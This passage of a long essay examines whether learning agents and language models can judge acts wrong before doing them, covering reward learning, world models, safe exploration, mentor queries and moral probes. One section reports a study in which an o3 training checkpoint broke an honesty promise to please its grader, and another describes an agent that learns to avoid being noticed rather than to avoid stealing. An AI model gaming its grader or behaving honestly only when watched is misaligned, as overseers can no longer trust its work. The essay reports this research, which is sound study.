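The average reward the agent predicts still isn't the same as prospective rightness, even if the reward is a good one, because it depends on what the agent's state records. If the visitor has pinned a note to the umbrella inviting people to borrow it, and the robot's sensors don't register notes, the robot will score this umbrella like any other. The average also reflects how often each outcome occurred in training. If people notice half of all thefts in the real house, the true average is −0.8, but a robot trained in a house where they notice a quarter will keep stealing until it learns otherwise.

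Because of the "max" in its formula, Q-learning values each move as if every later move will be the best one available. In a standard demonstration, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for falling off, and it picks one move in ten at random so that it keeps exploring. Q-learning gives the highest estimates to the short path along the edge, where the agent's random moves keep taking it over the cliff. A related algorithm called Sarsa bases its estimates on the moves the agent actually makes next, and learns to take a longer path away from the edge. A doctor would make Q-learning's mistake if she prescribed the drug that would be best if she checked on the patient every day, knowing that she often forgets.

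### What a model of the world adds

A model-based errand robot might have learned that visitors come back for their belongings, that it is still raining, and that people without umbrellas get wet. It could then predict that taking a visitor's umbrella would leave the visitor to walk home soaked, even if it had never stolen anything or lost any reward for theft. The robot with shared features couldn't do this, because it needed some penalised thefts to learn from.

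But the prediction affects the robot's choice only if the reward function counts the visitor's discomfort. Otherwise the robot can predict the harm accurately and still take the umbrella.

An agent may contain a model of its environment even if nobody designed it to have one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices between two incompatible ways of satisfying a goal. For example, someone could ask the robot to take an umbrella 50 times and be noticed either at most 12 times or more than 12 times. The outcome it tries to achieve is the one it treats as more likely. Repeating the request with different thresholds narrows down the probability of being noticed.

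Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and succeeds at each at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a result has a 25% chance and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 32 percentage points when n is 5, but no more than about 9 when n is 50. An agent that carries out long plans well must therefore have a fairly accurate model. Richens and colleagues also showed that this doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate results, because even a perfect agent of that kind can make choices that give no information about the probabilities.

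The formula is less informative about rare events. If an overdose follows one dose in a thousand, the bound at n = 50 is about 0.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the true probability. A very capable agent could therefore have learned almost nothing about the risk of overdose. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it does not cover irreversible harm such as a resident's death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes other assumptions, extending the result to less general agents, agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment, though the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

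These theorems make it harder to argue that reward-trained agents can't look ahead. They don't answer the objection to reward, because the model predicts what will happen but doesn't set the agent's goals.

### Where right and wrong fit in a reward learner

If a designer writes a reward for morality, it isn't obvious which part of the system would represent an act as wrong. To work this out, Knoks and Slavkovik first consider an agent whose reward stands for its own self-interest and ask which evaluative words apply to each part. They then suppose a separate moral reward with the same structure.

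| Part of the learner | Good or bad | Right or wrong | Fitting or unfitting | A reason for or against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An act in a state | Yes | Yes, depending on whether the best policy includes it | Yes, by the same test | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | Yes | No, because rewards come in degrees | No | Yes, with difficulties |

An act can have a low immediate reward and still be part of the best policy, as when a robot goes out in the rain to buy an umbrella. An act is wrong, whatever its immediate reward, if the policy with the highest total moral reward doesn't include it. To judge an act before trying it, the robot would therefore have to compare its estimates of the total moral reward each available act would lead to.

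If only acts in the best policy are right, then lending a neighbour an umbrella is wrong whenever some other act would earn slightly more moral reward. Knoks and Slavkovik don't discuss this consequence, which is awkward because most people think many acts are permissible without being the best available.

The entry for "fitting" is also odd because it leaves out the agent's reasons. The paper explains fittingness as getting things right in response to a situation. Giving to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but giving because most of its doctors have brown eyes isn't. Yet an act can belong to the best policy whatever the agent's reason for choosing it.

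Their main complaint is that a single reward can't represent different kinds of reasons separately. A reward of −2.6 can count as a reason against taking the umbrella, but a real decision usually involves several reasons of different kinds. Smoking a cigarette is good for someone because it is pleasant and bad for her because it damages her health, and a single reward would record only the net value. They make the same point about morality with the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and sees a child drowning. She should save the child, but the promise still counts, which is why she owes her friend an apology. A single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason, so nothing in it would correspond to the broken promise.

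Mixing moral and non-moral rewards makes this worse. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a version of Pac-Man that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. The rewards it inferred included about −0.97 for eating a ghost and +0.55 for clearing all the dots. They argue that the resulting policy isn't a moral one, because the numbers combine an ethical penalty with points for playing well.

One reply is that a reward can be a list of numbers, or vector, with an entry for each thing that matters, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning. Taking the visitor's umbrella might score −3.6 for consent and +1 for errands, while leaving it scores 0 for both. Vishwanath and colleagues found 13 papers in machine ethics that use this approach. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' version, which Knoks and Slavkovik examine, the designer ranks the values and the agent maximises the highest one first. If consent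 ranks above errands, the robot leaves the umbrella, however useful taking it would be.

Knoks and Slavkovik think this is an improvement, since the agent now has something like separate moral reasons. But they object that the ranking is fixed, whereas most philosophers think the relative importance of two reasons can change with the situation. Suppose the tenant is having a severe allergic reaction, and the only adrenaline pen in the house belongs to a housemate who is out. A robot that always puts consent first would not take the pen without permission. Putting safety first would save her, but the robot would also take a stranger's umbrella to reduce her risk of a cold very slightly. They also object to treating the agent's own achievement as one of the ethical values. If achievement ranks above any of the others, the agent will sometimes put its task ahead of what is moral.

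The other reply is that a reward can depend on the act as well as on what follows. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning builds in a crude form of utilitarianism, because the agent picks the act it expects to produce the most of some non-moral good, with reward in place of pleasure. That is a fair description of the robot that learns from complaints. But a designer can subtract 3.6 whenever the robot takes something without consent, whether or not anyone notices, like the −10 for deceiving the care-home resident. Several of the papers in Vishwanath and colleagues' review use a similar task, the "public civility game", in which an agent whose path is blocked by rubbish must learn to put it in a bin and not throw it at other agents.

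This shows that rewards can concern more than results, but it doesn't fully resolve Roff's objection, because the agent still adds everything up. It would steal for an errand worth 5, since 5 − 3.6 is positive, and it would steal one umbrella today if that saved it from stealing two tomorrow. Someone who thinks theft is always forbidden would accept neither trade. Vishwanath and colleagues class 12 papers as deontological, meaning based on duties or rules, but some of these papers describe systems that encode norms and then maximise a total, so the label doesn't show that any of the systems would refuse such trades. Roff suggests limiting what an AI may do, which would exclude some acts from the sum.

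### How learned objectives carry over

Even a well-designed reward helps an agent judge untried acts only if the agent learns the intended objective from it. There is little direct evidence about moral rewards. *MoralReason* (2025) notes that Tennant and colleagues trained a language model with moral rewards in simple strategic games, and that the model's behaviour carried over to similar games. The paper objects that the training and test games were too alike to prove the model had generalised.

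*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes, where it was usually in the top left corner. The reward was always for reaching the cheese. But a mouse that always went to the corner would do almost as well in training, and the researchers proved that ordinary training can produce this behavior. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average. If the cheese is somewhere else in no more than 1% of the mazes, going to the corner lowers the average score by at most 0.01, so training can stop at that policy.

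The experimental results were consistent with this. In two of three environments, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the wrong goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. In one of the two environments that needed about 10%, the mouse collected keys to open chests. It trained mostly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, where every key was useful. In mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, a mouse with the wrong goal keeps collecting keys after it has enough to open every chest.

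The errand robot could fail in the same way even if its reward were correct. An inspector might penalise every theft, including those nobody noticed at the time. But if only 1% of the thefts in training went unnoticed, a robot following "don't get noticed" would earn nearly as much reward as one following "don't steal".

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train the agent more often where its regret is greatest, meaning where its score falls furthest below the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese does very badly when the cheese is far from the corner, so it gets more mazes like that. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of the original mazes, every regret-based method they tried learned the right goal. The methods did less well when such mazes were rarer. In the task with keys and chests, one method did worse than standard training because it estimated the best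 possible score badly. The remedy also depends on accurate rewards in the rare cases, which a designer is likely to lack for unnoticed wrongs.

Extra variety may not help if the agent has learned to pursue the approval of whatever scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's language model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents which said that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained other copies on documents that said the reverse. They used training documents because a model that read these claims in its instructions might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

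Each copy then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader, much as the robot's honesty depended on who was in the hall. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made all the copies somewhat more honest, so the gap between each version's two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

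They point out that a model like this can score as well in training as one that does what its developers intend. A new maze can reveal that a mouse prefers corners, but a new graded task doesn't reveal that a model seeks approval, because the model will try to please the new grader too. The forum post *Physics of RL* goes further with a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The o3 results are consistent with that, but they compare earlier and later points in a single run, so the increase could come from the amount of training rather than its variety.

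## Must a learning system do wrong to find out that it is wrong?

The errand robot that rated taking an umbrella at −2.6 had never taken one, but it had taken other things and lost reward for it. Learning this way may be acceptable when the harm is that a housemate loses some milk. But nobody wants the robot to give a frail resident a sedative in order to learn that the drug can stop her breathing. Researchers call the problem of learning about dangerous acts without doing them "safe exploration".

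### Learning as if every mistake could be undone

Theorists often judge a learning method by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than the best available policy or some other standard. Under a typical guarantee, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose an agent earns 0 on each of its first 1,000 steps, when it could have earned 1. If it then acts perfectly, its average regret after a million steps is only 0.001.

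This works only if the agent can recover from those early steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes the assumptions theorists usually make to ensure that it can. In the simplest models, the agent's acts have no permanent effects. In reinforcement learning, theorists tend to assume either that the agent can undo the effects of any act or that the environment resets after each attempt, as a video game does.

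Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that measuring regret only from wherever the agent has ended up is a less obvious version of the assumption. By that measure, a driverless car that has wrecked itself makes no further mistakes, since nothing it could do now would be better. Their simple example, "Heaven or Hell", shows what happens without such assumptions. One act leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell which is which, and can't go back after trying one.

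When harm is irreversible, small risks add up quickly. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 0.66% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of avoiding it for 500 rounds. A robot that makes ten decisions a day about medicines would reach 500 in 50 days. For a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 500, the risk of each decision would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

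*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a highly intelligent agent can't explore everything and still stay out of trouble. The proof concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which, in any environment a computer could simulate, eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. This requirement is weak because it disregards all past mistakes, yet any agent that meets it is certain in the long run to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself.

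The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to do something risky, but stops after doing it n times.
2. There is a possible environment that would have looked exactly the same so far, but in which doing it once more would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's observations can't rule this environment out, and the agent has to do well in it too. So it must try again.
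4. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent never stops trying.
5. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that had already found such a reward could stop exploring.

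The theorem applies to any event, including moral wrongs such as a robot drugging a resident who has refused. A robot that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually either do this or run out of opportunities to do it. Learning after the first time that it is wrong wouldn't make the robot stop, because doing it again might still lead to the maximum reward.

Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never found out for certain. An agent can accept the same kind of ignorance if it starts with probabilities for different possibilities and updates them as it learns. In their example, a safe act always gives a reward of 0.5. A second act gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Always choosing the safe act has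 a value of 0.5. Trying the second act once at the start raises this to about 0.59, so the agent should experiment. But if the second act still gives nothing at step 100, another try has a value of at most about 0.46, and the agent should give up. It might miss something good, and its decision to stop depends on the probabilities it started with.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can't safely try an act may be able to ask a mentor about it. In a model that Plaut and colleagues set out in 2024, the agent faces one situation per round and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each act has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. A catastrophe can be any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.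 Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds.

The agent never finds out how risky its acts were, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It therefore gets no outcome feedback at all. It learns only from what the mentor does, and has to apply this to new situations. The model assumes that it can do so when the situations are similar:

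|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

- x is the present situation, and x′ is another one.
- m(x) is what the mentor would do in x, and m(x′) is what the mentor would do in x′.
- μ(x, a) is the chance that act a avoids catastrophe in x.
- L sets how quickly advice becomes unreliable as situations become less alike.

If L is 0.1 and the two situations are 0.02 apart, copying what the mentor did in the other situation changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.

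Their negative theorem shows that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking the mentor in a substantial share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, in a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two acts is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section says nothing about the others. With L at 1, local generalisation allows the wrong act to carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000.

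Over a million rounds, the agent asks 1,000 questions, so at least 9,000 sections never get one. It has to guess in those sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. More questions would help in this example, but the proof can use narrower sections to offset them. The number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions, so that most sections never get one, but more slowly than the number of rounds, because a wrong guess does less harm in a narrower section. Such a number exists unless the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

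The example is hard because the mentor's choices follow no pattern. In the positive theorem, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in the ordinary way if no mistake were catastrophic. For instance, the mentor might call a doctor whenever a resident's temperature is above a certain number, and the agent only has to work out the number. The agent then does the following:

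1. It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following.
2. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of each policy that would have chosen differently.
3. In other rounds, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the act that policy recommends.
4. If it has seen the mentor do the same thing in a similar enough situation, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks.

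The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the extra risk from each. The reweighting keeps the agent from differing often from the mentor. When it does differ, the mentor has done the same thing in a nearby situation, so the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. If the agent uses a stricter test of similarity for longer runs, the total extra risk approaches zero. The agent also asks questions in a smaller share of rounds, because it gradually runs out of situations unlike any it has asked about.

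An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, so the 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in environments where they can't undo their mistakes. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven scores very badly.

The proof splits the agent's regret into two parts. One comes from choosing worse acts than the mentor would have chosen in the same situations. The other comes from ending up in worse situations, and is harder to limit because one mistake can lower the reward in every later round. But if the total extra risk of such a mistake is 2% over 1,000 rounds, and the reward per round is at most 1, the expected loss is at most about 20 out of a possible 1,000. In general, the expected loss is at most the extra risk multiplied by slightly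 more than the number of rounds. Because the extra risk shrinks as the runs get longer, the average loss per round approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues accept that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds this is about 3% with one dimension, but 53% with ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples would greatly reduce the number of questions.

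The need to measure similarity is a particular problem for moral judgement. If the care-home robot's measure leaves out consent, the robot may treat a hidden sedative as so similar to requested vitamin powder that it doesn't ask. A measure that included consent would rate the two cases as very different, but someone would have to know beforehand that consent matters.

These theorems also guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. If the night staff often hide tablets, a robot that learns from them can have no regret in the technical sense and still drug people. Plaut and colleagues think that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for that purpose.

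Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose the act, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They think it would be better to let the agent choose and have the mentor veto dangerous acts, if the mentor can reliably recognise them. But a mentor who would never carry out some complicated and dangerous plan might still fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it.

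An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents with this option and proves that one that always acts in the first round, regardless of the situation, can have infinite expected regret. A cautious agent can do well by acting only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't safely learn which acts are worth doing.

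### Cake or Death

Instead of asking what a mentor would do, an agent might ask which values are correct. The agent in Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem can do this when it doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake or kill three people. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, work out what each policy is worth if the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely and its companion always knows the answer:

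| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bake | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what the companion says is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

At even odds, asking has the highest expected value. If the agent couldn't ask, it would kill, because killing has an expected value of 1.5 and baking has an expected value of 0.5. It would bake only if it was more than 75% sure that baking was ethical. If asking reduced the expected value by more than 0.5, the agent would kill without asking. If it asks and the companion says that killing is ethical, it kills three people.

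The agent chooses to kill so readily because the problem doesn't penalize wrongful killing. If a wrongful killing counted for −10, killing would have an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5, and an agent that couldn't ask would bake a cake. To choose that penalty, the designer would already have to know that killing people by mistake is much worse than failing to bake them a cake.

Abel and colleagues do solve a different problem. In Armstrong's version, the agent's goal could change as it learned about ethics, so it might avoid learning something that would give it a harder goal. Abel and colleagues treat the correct values as a fixed but hidden fact about the world. The agent's beliefs can change but its goal stays the same, so it can't make the goal easier by staying ignorant.

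### The Burning Room

In the paper's other example, somebody sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether she values the object or the robot more. If there is a fire, the short route gives it a 70% chance of burning. The long route is safe for the robot, but there is a 5% chance that the object will burn before it arrives. Asking which she values more costs 0.5. With no discounting of later rewards, the paper's figures for a fire are:

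| Policy | She values the robot more | She values the object more | Expected value at even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 | −2.25 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Abel and colleagues conclude that when there is a fire, the robot should ask. On their own figures, however, it does slightly better at even odds by taking the long route without asking. The answer changes its route only if she values the object more, and then the short route gains it just 0.8. Asking lowers its reward by 0.5, so if p is the probability that she values the object more, asking beats the long route only when 0.8p is greater than 0.5, which means p is above 62.5%. Above about 97%, the robot does better to go straight through the fire without asking. Discounting makes asking look worse, because asking delays the reward.

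The figures are also inconsistent with the rewards that the paper lists. The value of 5.7 for the long route leaves out a penalty of 10 if the object burns, and including it gives 5.2. The −11 assumes that the object is lost if the robot burns on the short route, but the 6.5 assumes that it is saved. The choice of correction affects whether the robot should ask:

| Assumptions | Long route | Ask, at even odds |
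| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper's figures | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Penalty included, object saved even if the robot burns | 5.2 | 5.35 |
| Penalty included, object lost if the robot burns | 5.2 | 4.7 |

Under the assumptions in the last row, the short route is never worth taking, so the robot would lose 0.5 to get an answer that couldn't change its decision.

An agent that maximises reward therefore asks only when it expects the answer to increase its reward by more than asking reduces it. Abel and colleagues think this makes their approach safer, because such an agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether doing so is wrong. That is true only if the agent already expects those experiments to greatly reduce its reward, and the agent in Cake or Death had no such expectation about killing.

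### Judging behaviour that nobody has carried out

A person can also judge an act before anyone does it if a system can show her what it would look like. In 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that does this in three stages:

1. The system learns from recorded behaviour how its environment works.
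2. It invents examples of behaviour and asks a person to label what happens as good, neutral or unsafe. From these labels it learns to predict rewards.
3. The agent plans its acts using both the model of the environment and the predicted rewards.

The system chooses its examples to be informative. Some are cases where its predictions are uncertain, and some are unlike any in its earlier queries. Others are cases it predicts will be very bad or very good. Including the very good ones helps to catch mistakes that an agent could exploit.

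Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with a runaway trolley. Suppose the system has only seen cases in which one track was empty or the trolley was already on the track with fewer people. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible and someone who refuses to divert a trolley towards anybody would make the same choice in all of these cases. To find out which view its user holds, the system needs to ask about a trolley heading for several people, with fewer people on the other track. The case can be hypothetical, so the system can ask about it without putting anyone in danger.

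A test of ReQueST used a simple navigation game in which the agent trained far from a trap but later had to start near it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Systems that learned only from behaviour in the training environment recognised none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from a program that already knew the correct answers, so the experiment didn't show whether real people could provide them.

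In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had human contractors spend 160 hours exploring a simulated arena, where an agent would have to collect apples without falling off the edge, and 10 hours rating imagined behaviour. This training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid falling without any recordings of falls because the people rating its imagined behaviour already knew that edges are dangerous.

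In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person drive a car inside a learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately make some unsafe moves. People then compared pairs of clips and could give safety as the reason for preferring one. The system can give safety more influence on what it learns, for example by treating a preference based on safety as certain and one based on speed as only 75% certain. In their experiments, giving reasons could make the car safer, though it sometimes performed worse as a result.

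Unlike Rahtz and colleagues, they recommend including some failures in the simulator's training data. These can be past accidents or controlled substitutes, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because a rater can mark a position near a cliff edge as unsafe without seeing a fall, while a simulator trained without any examples of collisions may not predict one correctly.

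Robots can also practise in learned simulators. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that generates missed grasps and accidental contact with other objects, so that a robot can learn to avoid them without repeatedly failing on real equipment. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe act look acceptable, and that errors can build up over a long imagined sequence. An agent that picks the act with the best predicted result will also tend to pick acts whose results the model overestimates.

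Even accurate predictions don't help an agent that ignores them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine AI models simulate an act before doing it. In tasks that involved acting, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, and the models misused about 15% of the predictions. Having a simulator sometimes lowered performance, by up to 5%. The models included GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so current agents may do better.

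Simulation is also less useful when the wrong is not visible. Anyone can see that a car has left the road, but a clip of a resident eating yoghurt and then sleeping well looks harmless unless the rater knows that the yoghurt contains a drug she has refused, and understands why that matters.

### Where the knowledge comes from

A learning system can find out that an action is wrong without taking it, but it needs some source of information besides its own trials. Designers can build in assumptions, such as a penalty for killing people or a rule against acting in unfamiliar situations. A mentor can answer the system's questions, or people can rate imagined behaviour. The system can also learn from records of what people and other machines have done, including the human-written text used to train language models.

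Built-in assumptions can be wrong or too cautious, mentors and raters can pass on their own mistakes, and records may leave out harms that nobody noticed.

This supports the sceptic's argument about agents that know only the results of their own acts. In Heaven or Hell, such an agent can't know which act to avoid, but a person with no other information couldn't know either. The boy who decided not to jump had presumably fallen from lower heights, and adults had probably warned him about higher ones.

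Mill and Ross would disagree on a separate question, whether somebody has to do something wrong before anyone can know that it is wrong. Either way, a robot can learn by asking a mentor, because it doesn't need to know how the mentor found out.

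## What moral judgements do language models get from text, and how good are they?

An agent that can't safely try an act can ask a mentor about it, and a language model gets something similar from human writing. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in that writing and is adjusted according to how well it did.

### How predicting text can lead to a verdict

In an invented passage, a carer crushes a tablet into a man's yoghurt without telling him, and when his daughter finds out she is "furious". To predict that last word, a language model gives a probability to every possible word. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual word, so the penalty is about 0.5 if it gave "furious" a 60% chance and about 3 if it gave it 5%. In another passage, the man has asked the carer to stir the tablet in, and his daughter is "grateful". A model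 that uses only the mention of tablets and yoghurt has to make the same prediction both times, so it does badly on at least one passage, but a model that also uses whether the man agreed can do well on both.

Training on a huge number of passages favours models that represent things like consent and deception, because what people write depends on them. A language model can use other people's accounts of theft to learn the kind of feature that the errand robot could learn only by stealing. Someone can describe an act that appears in none of the passages, such as hiding a sedative in an astronaut's soup, and ask whether it is wrong. The model answers by predicting what would follow that question in human writing.

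The text that language models learn from contains moral rules and arguments, the expressions of disapproval that Adam Smith emphasised, and the reports of results that Mill relied on. It also contains defences of slavery, which the models learn to predict too. A model that has only been pretrained has no single verdict on slavery, because the likely next sentence in a slaveholder's letter differs from the likely next sentence in a modern textbook. Developers usually train the model further, using examples of good answers and people's ratings, so that it answers as one fairly consistent assistant.

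A language model can judge an act before observing the outcome of any act of that kind, but its judgement still draws on the experience of the people who wrote its training text.

An early system called Delphi learned verdicts more directly. Jiang and colleagues released it in 2021, after training a pretrained language model on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of their study in 2025. Delphi learned from judgements of acts, not outcomes. But it can't show what ordinary text teaches, because its extra training used labelled verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that a system of this kind predicts popular opinion and may not reason at all. They point out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would repeat people's mistakes.

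### What researchers find inside models

To separate the effects of text from those of reward, researchers need models that have only been pretrained, called base models. These are hard to question because they continue a text in the voice it started in, so some researchers examine the numbers inside them instead.

OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, turns a text into 2,048 numbers at each of its 16 layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number from one layer by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the text "moral" if the total is above a threshold. The 2,048 weights also define a direction along which moral texts differ most clearly from neutral ones.

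Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six of these probes on OLMo-2 1B and two larger base models. Each probe covered one category of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Each category had 32 training pairs, which matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic.

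The clearest evidence that text alone can produce moral distinctions comes from versions of OLMo-2 1B saved during pretraining, when the model was trained only to predict text. Before any training, the probes were right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose to 73% after 1,000 pretraining steps and about 97% after 5,000. The test sets were small, though, and even a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

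Reblitz-Richardson then compared the six directions, using a measure that is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. Six non-moral probes, for features such as past tense and grammatical correctness, averaged 0.013, or about 89 degrees. The model therefore seems to represent the six moral concerns separately, but with something in common that the non-moral features lack.

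The common part may be emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate the two. The design of the neutral examples also matters a great deal. When the six non-moral probes shared a single set of neutral sentences, their average rose to 0.53, higher than the moral figure. Giving each moral sentence its own neutral partner avoids that problem.

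The study also covered 300 dilemmas that set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours of agony, so care conflicts with authority. On average, the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for 11.8% of its direction, compared with 4.4% for pairs of foundations that weren't in the dilemma. The two foundations in a dilemma usually contributed about equally.

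Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict without having settled it. But a probe that only has to tell dilemmas from neutral text would pick up both concerns whichever side the model favoured. The two concerns also leave about 88% of each dilemma's direction unexplained. Some of that probably reflects style, since the dilemmas read like little stories and the other sentences like plain statements.

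These probes distinguish moral text from neutral text, but they don't distinguish right from wrong. They would work equally well on a model that encoded that the nurse's choice involved care and authority, but not whether she should have made it. A probe also shows only that information is present in the model, which might never use it when answering a question.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these gaps in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied seven base models and the versions of each that were further trained to follow instructions. They also compared moral violations with breaches of convention, a distinction Turiel tested in children, and tested the resulting directions on Reddit posts labelled by people. They detected all five foundations they examined in all seven base models. Some of the effects may be weak, because the reported minimum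 is that a direction ranks a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%.

These directions existed before further training, which changed them differently in different models. It made care stand out much more in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect what a model does by adding a foundation's direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily as the amount added increased. This is better evidence than a probe gives that models use the information. But rating care as more important on a questionnaire doesn't show that a model can recognise a particular act as uncaring.

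### How good is the reasoning?

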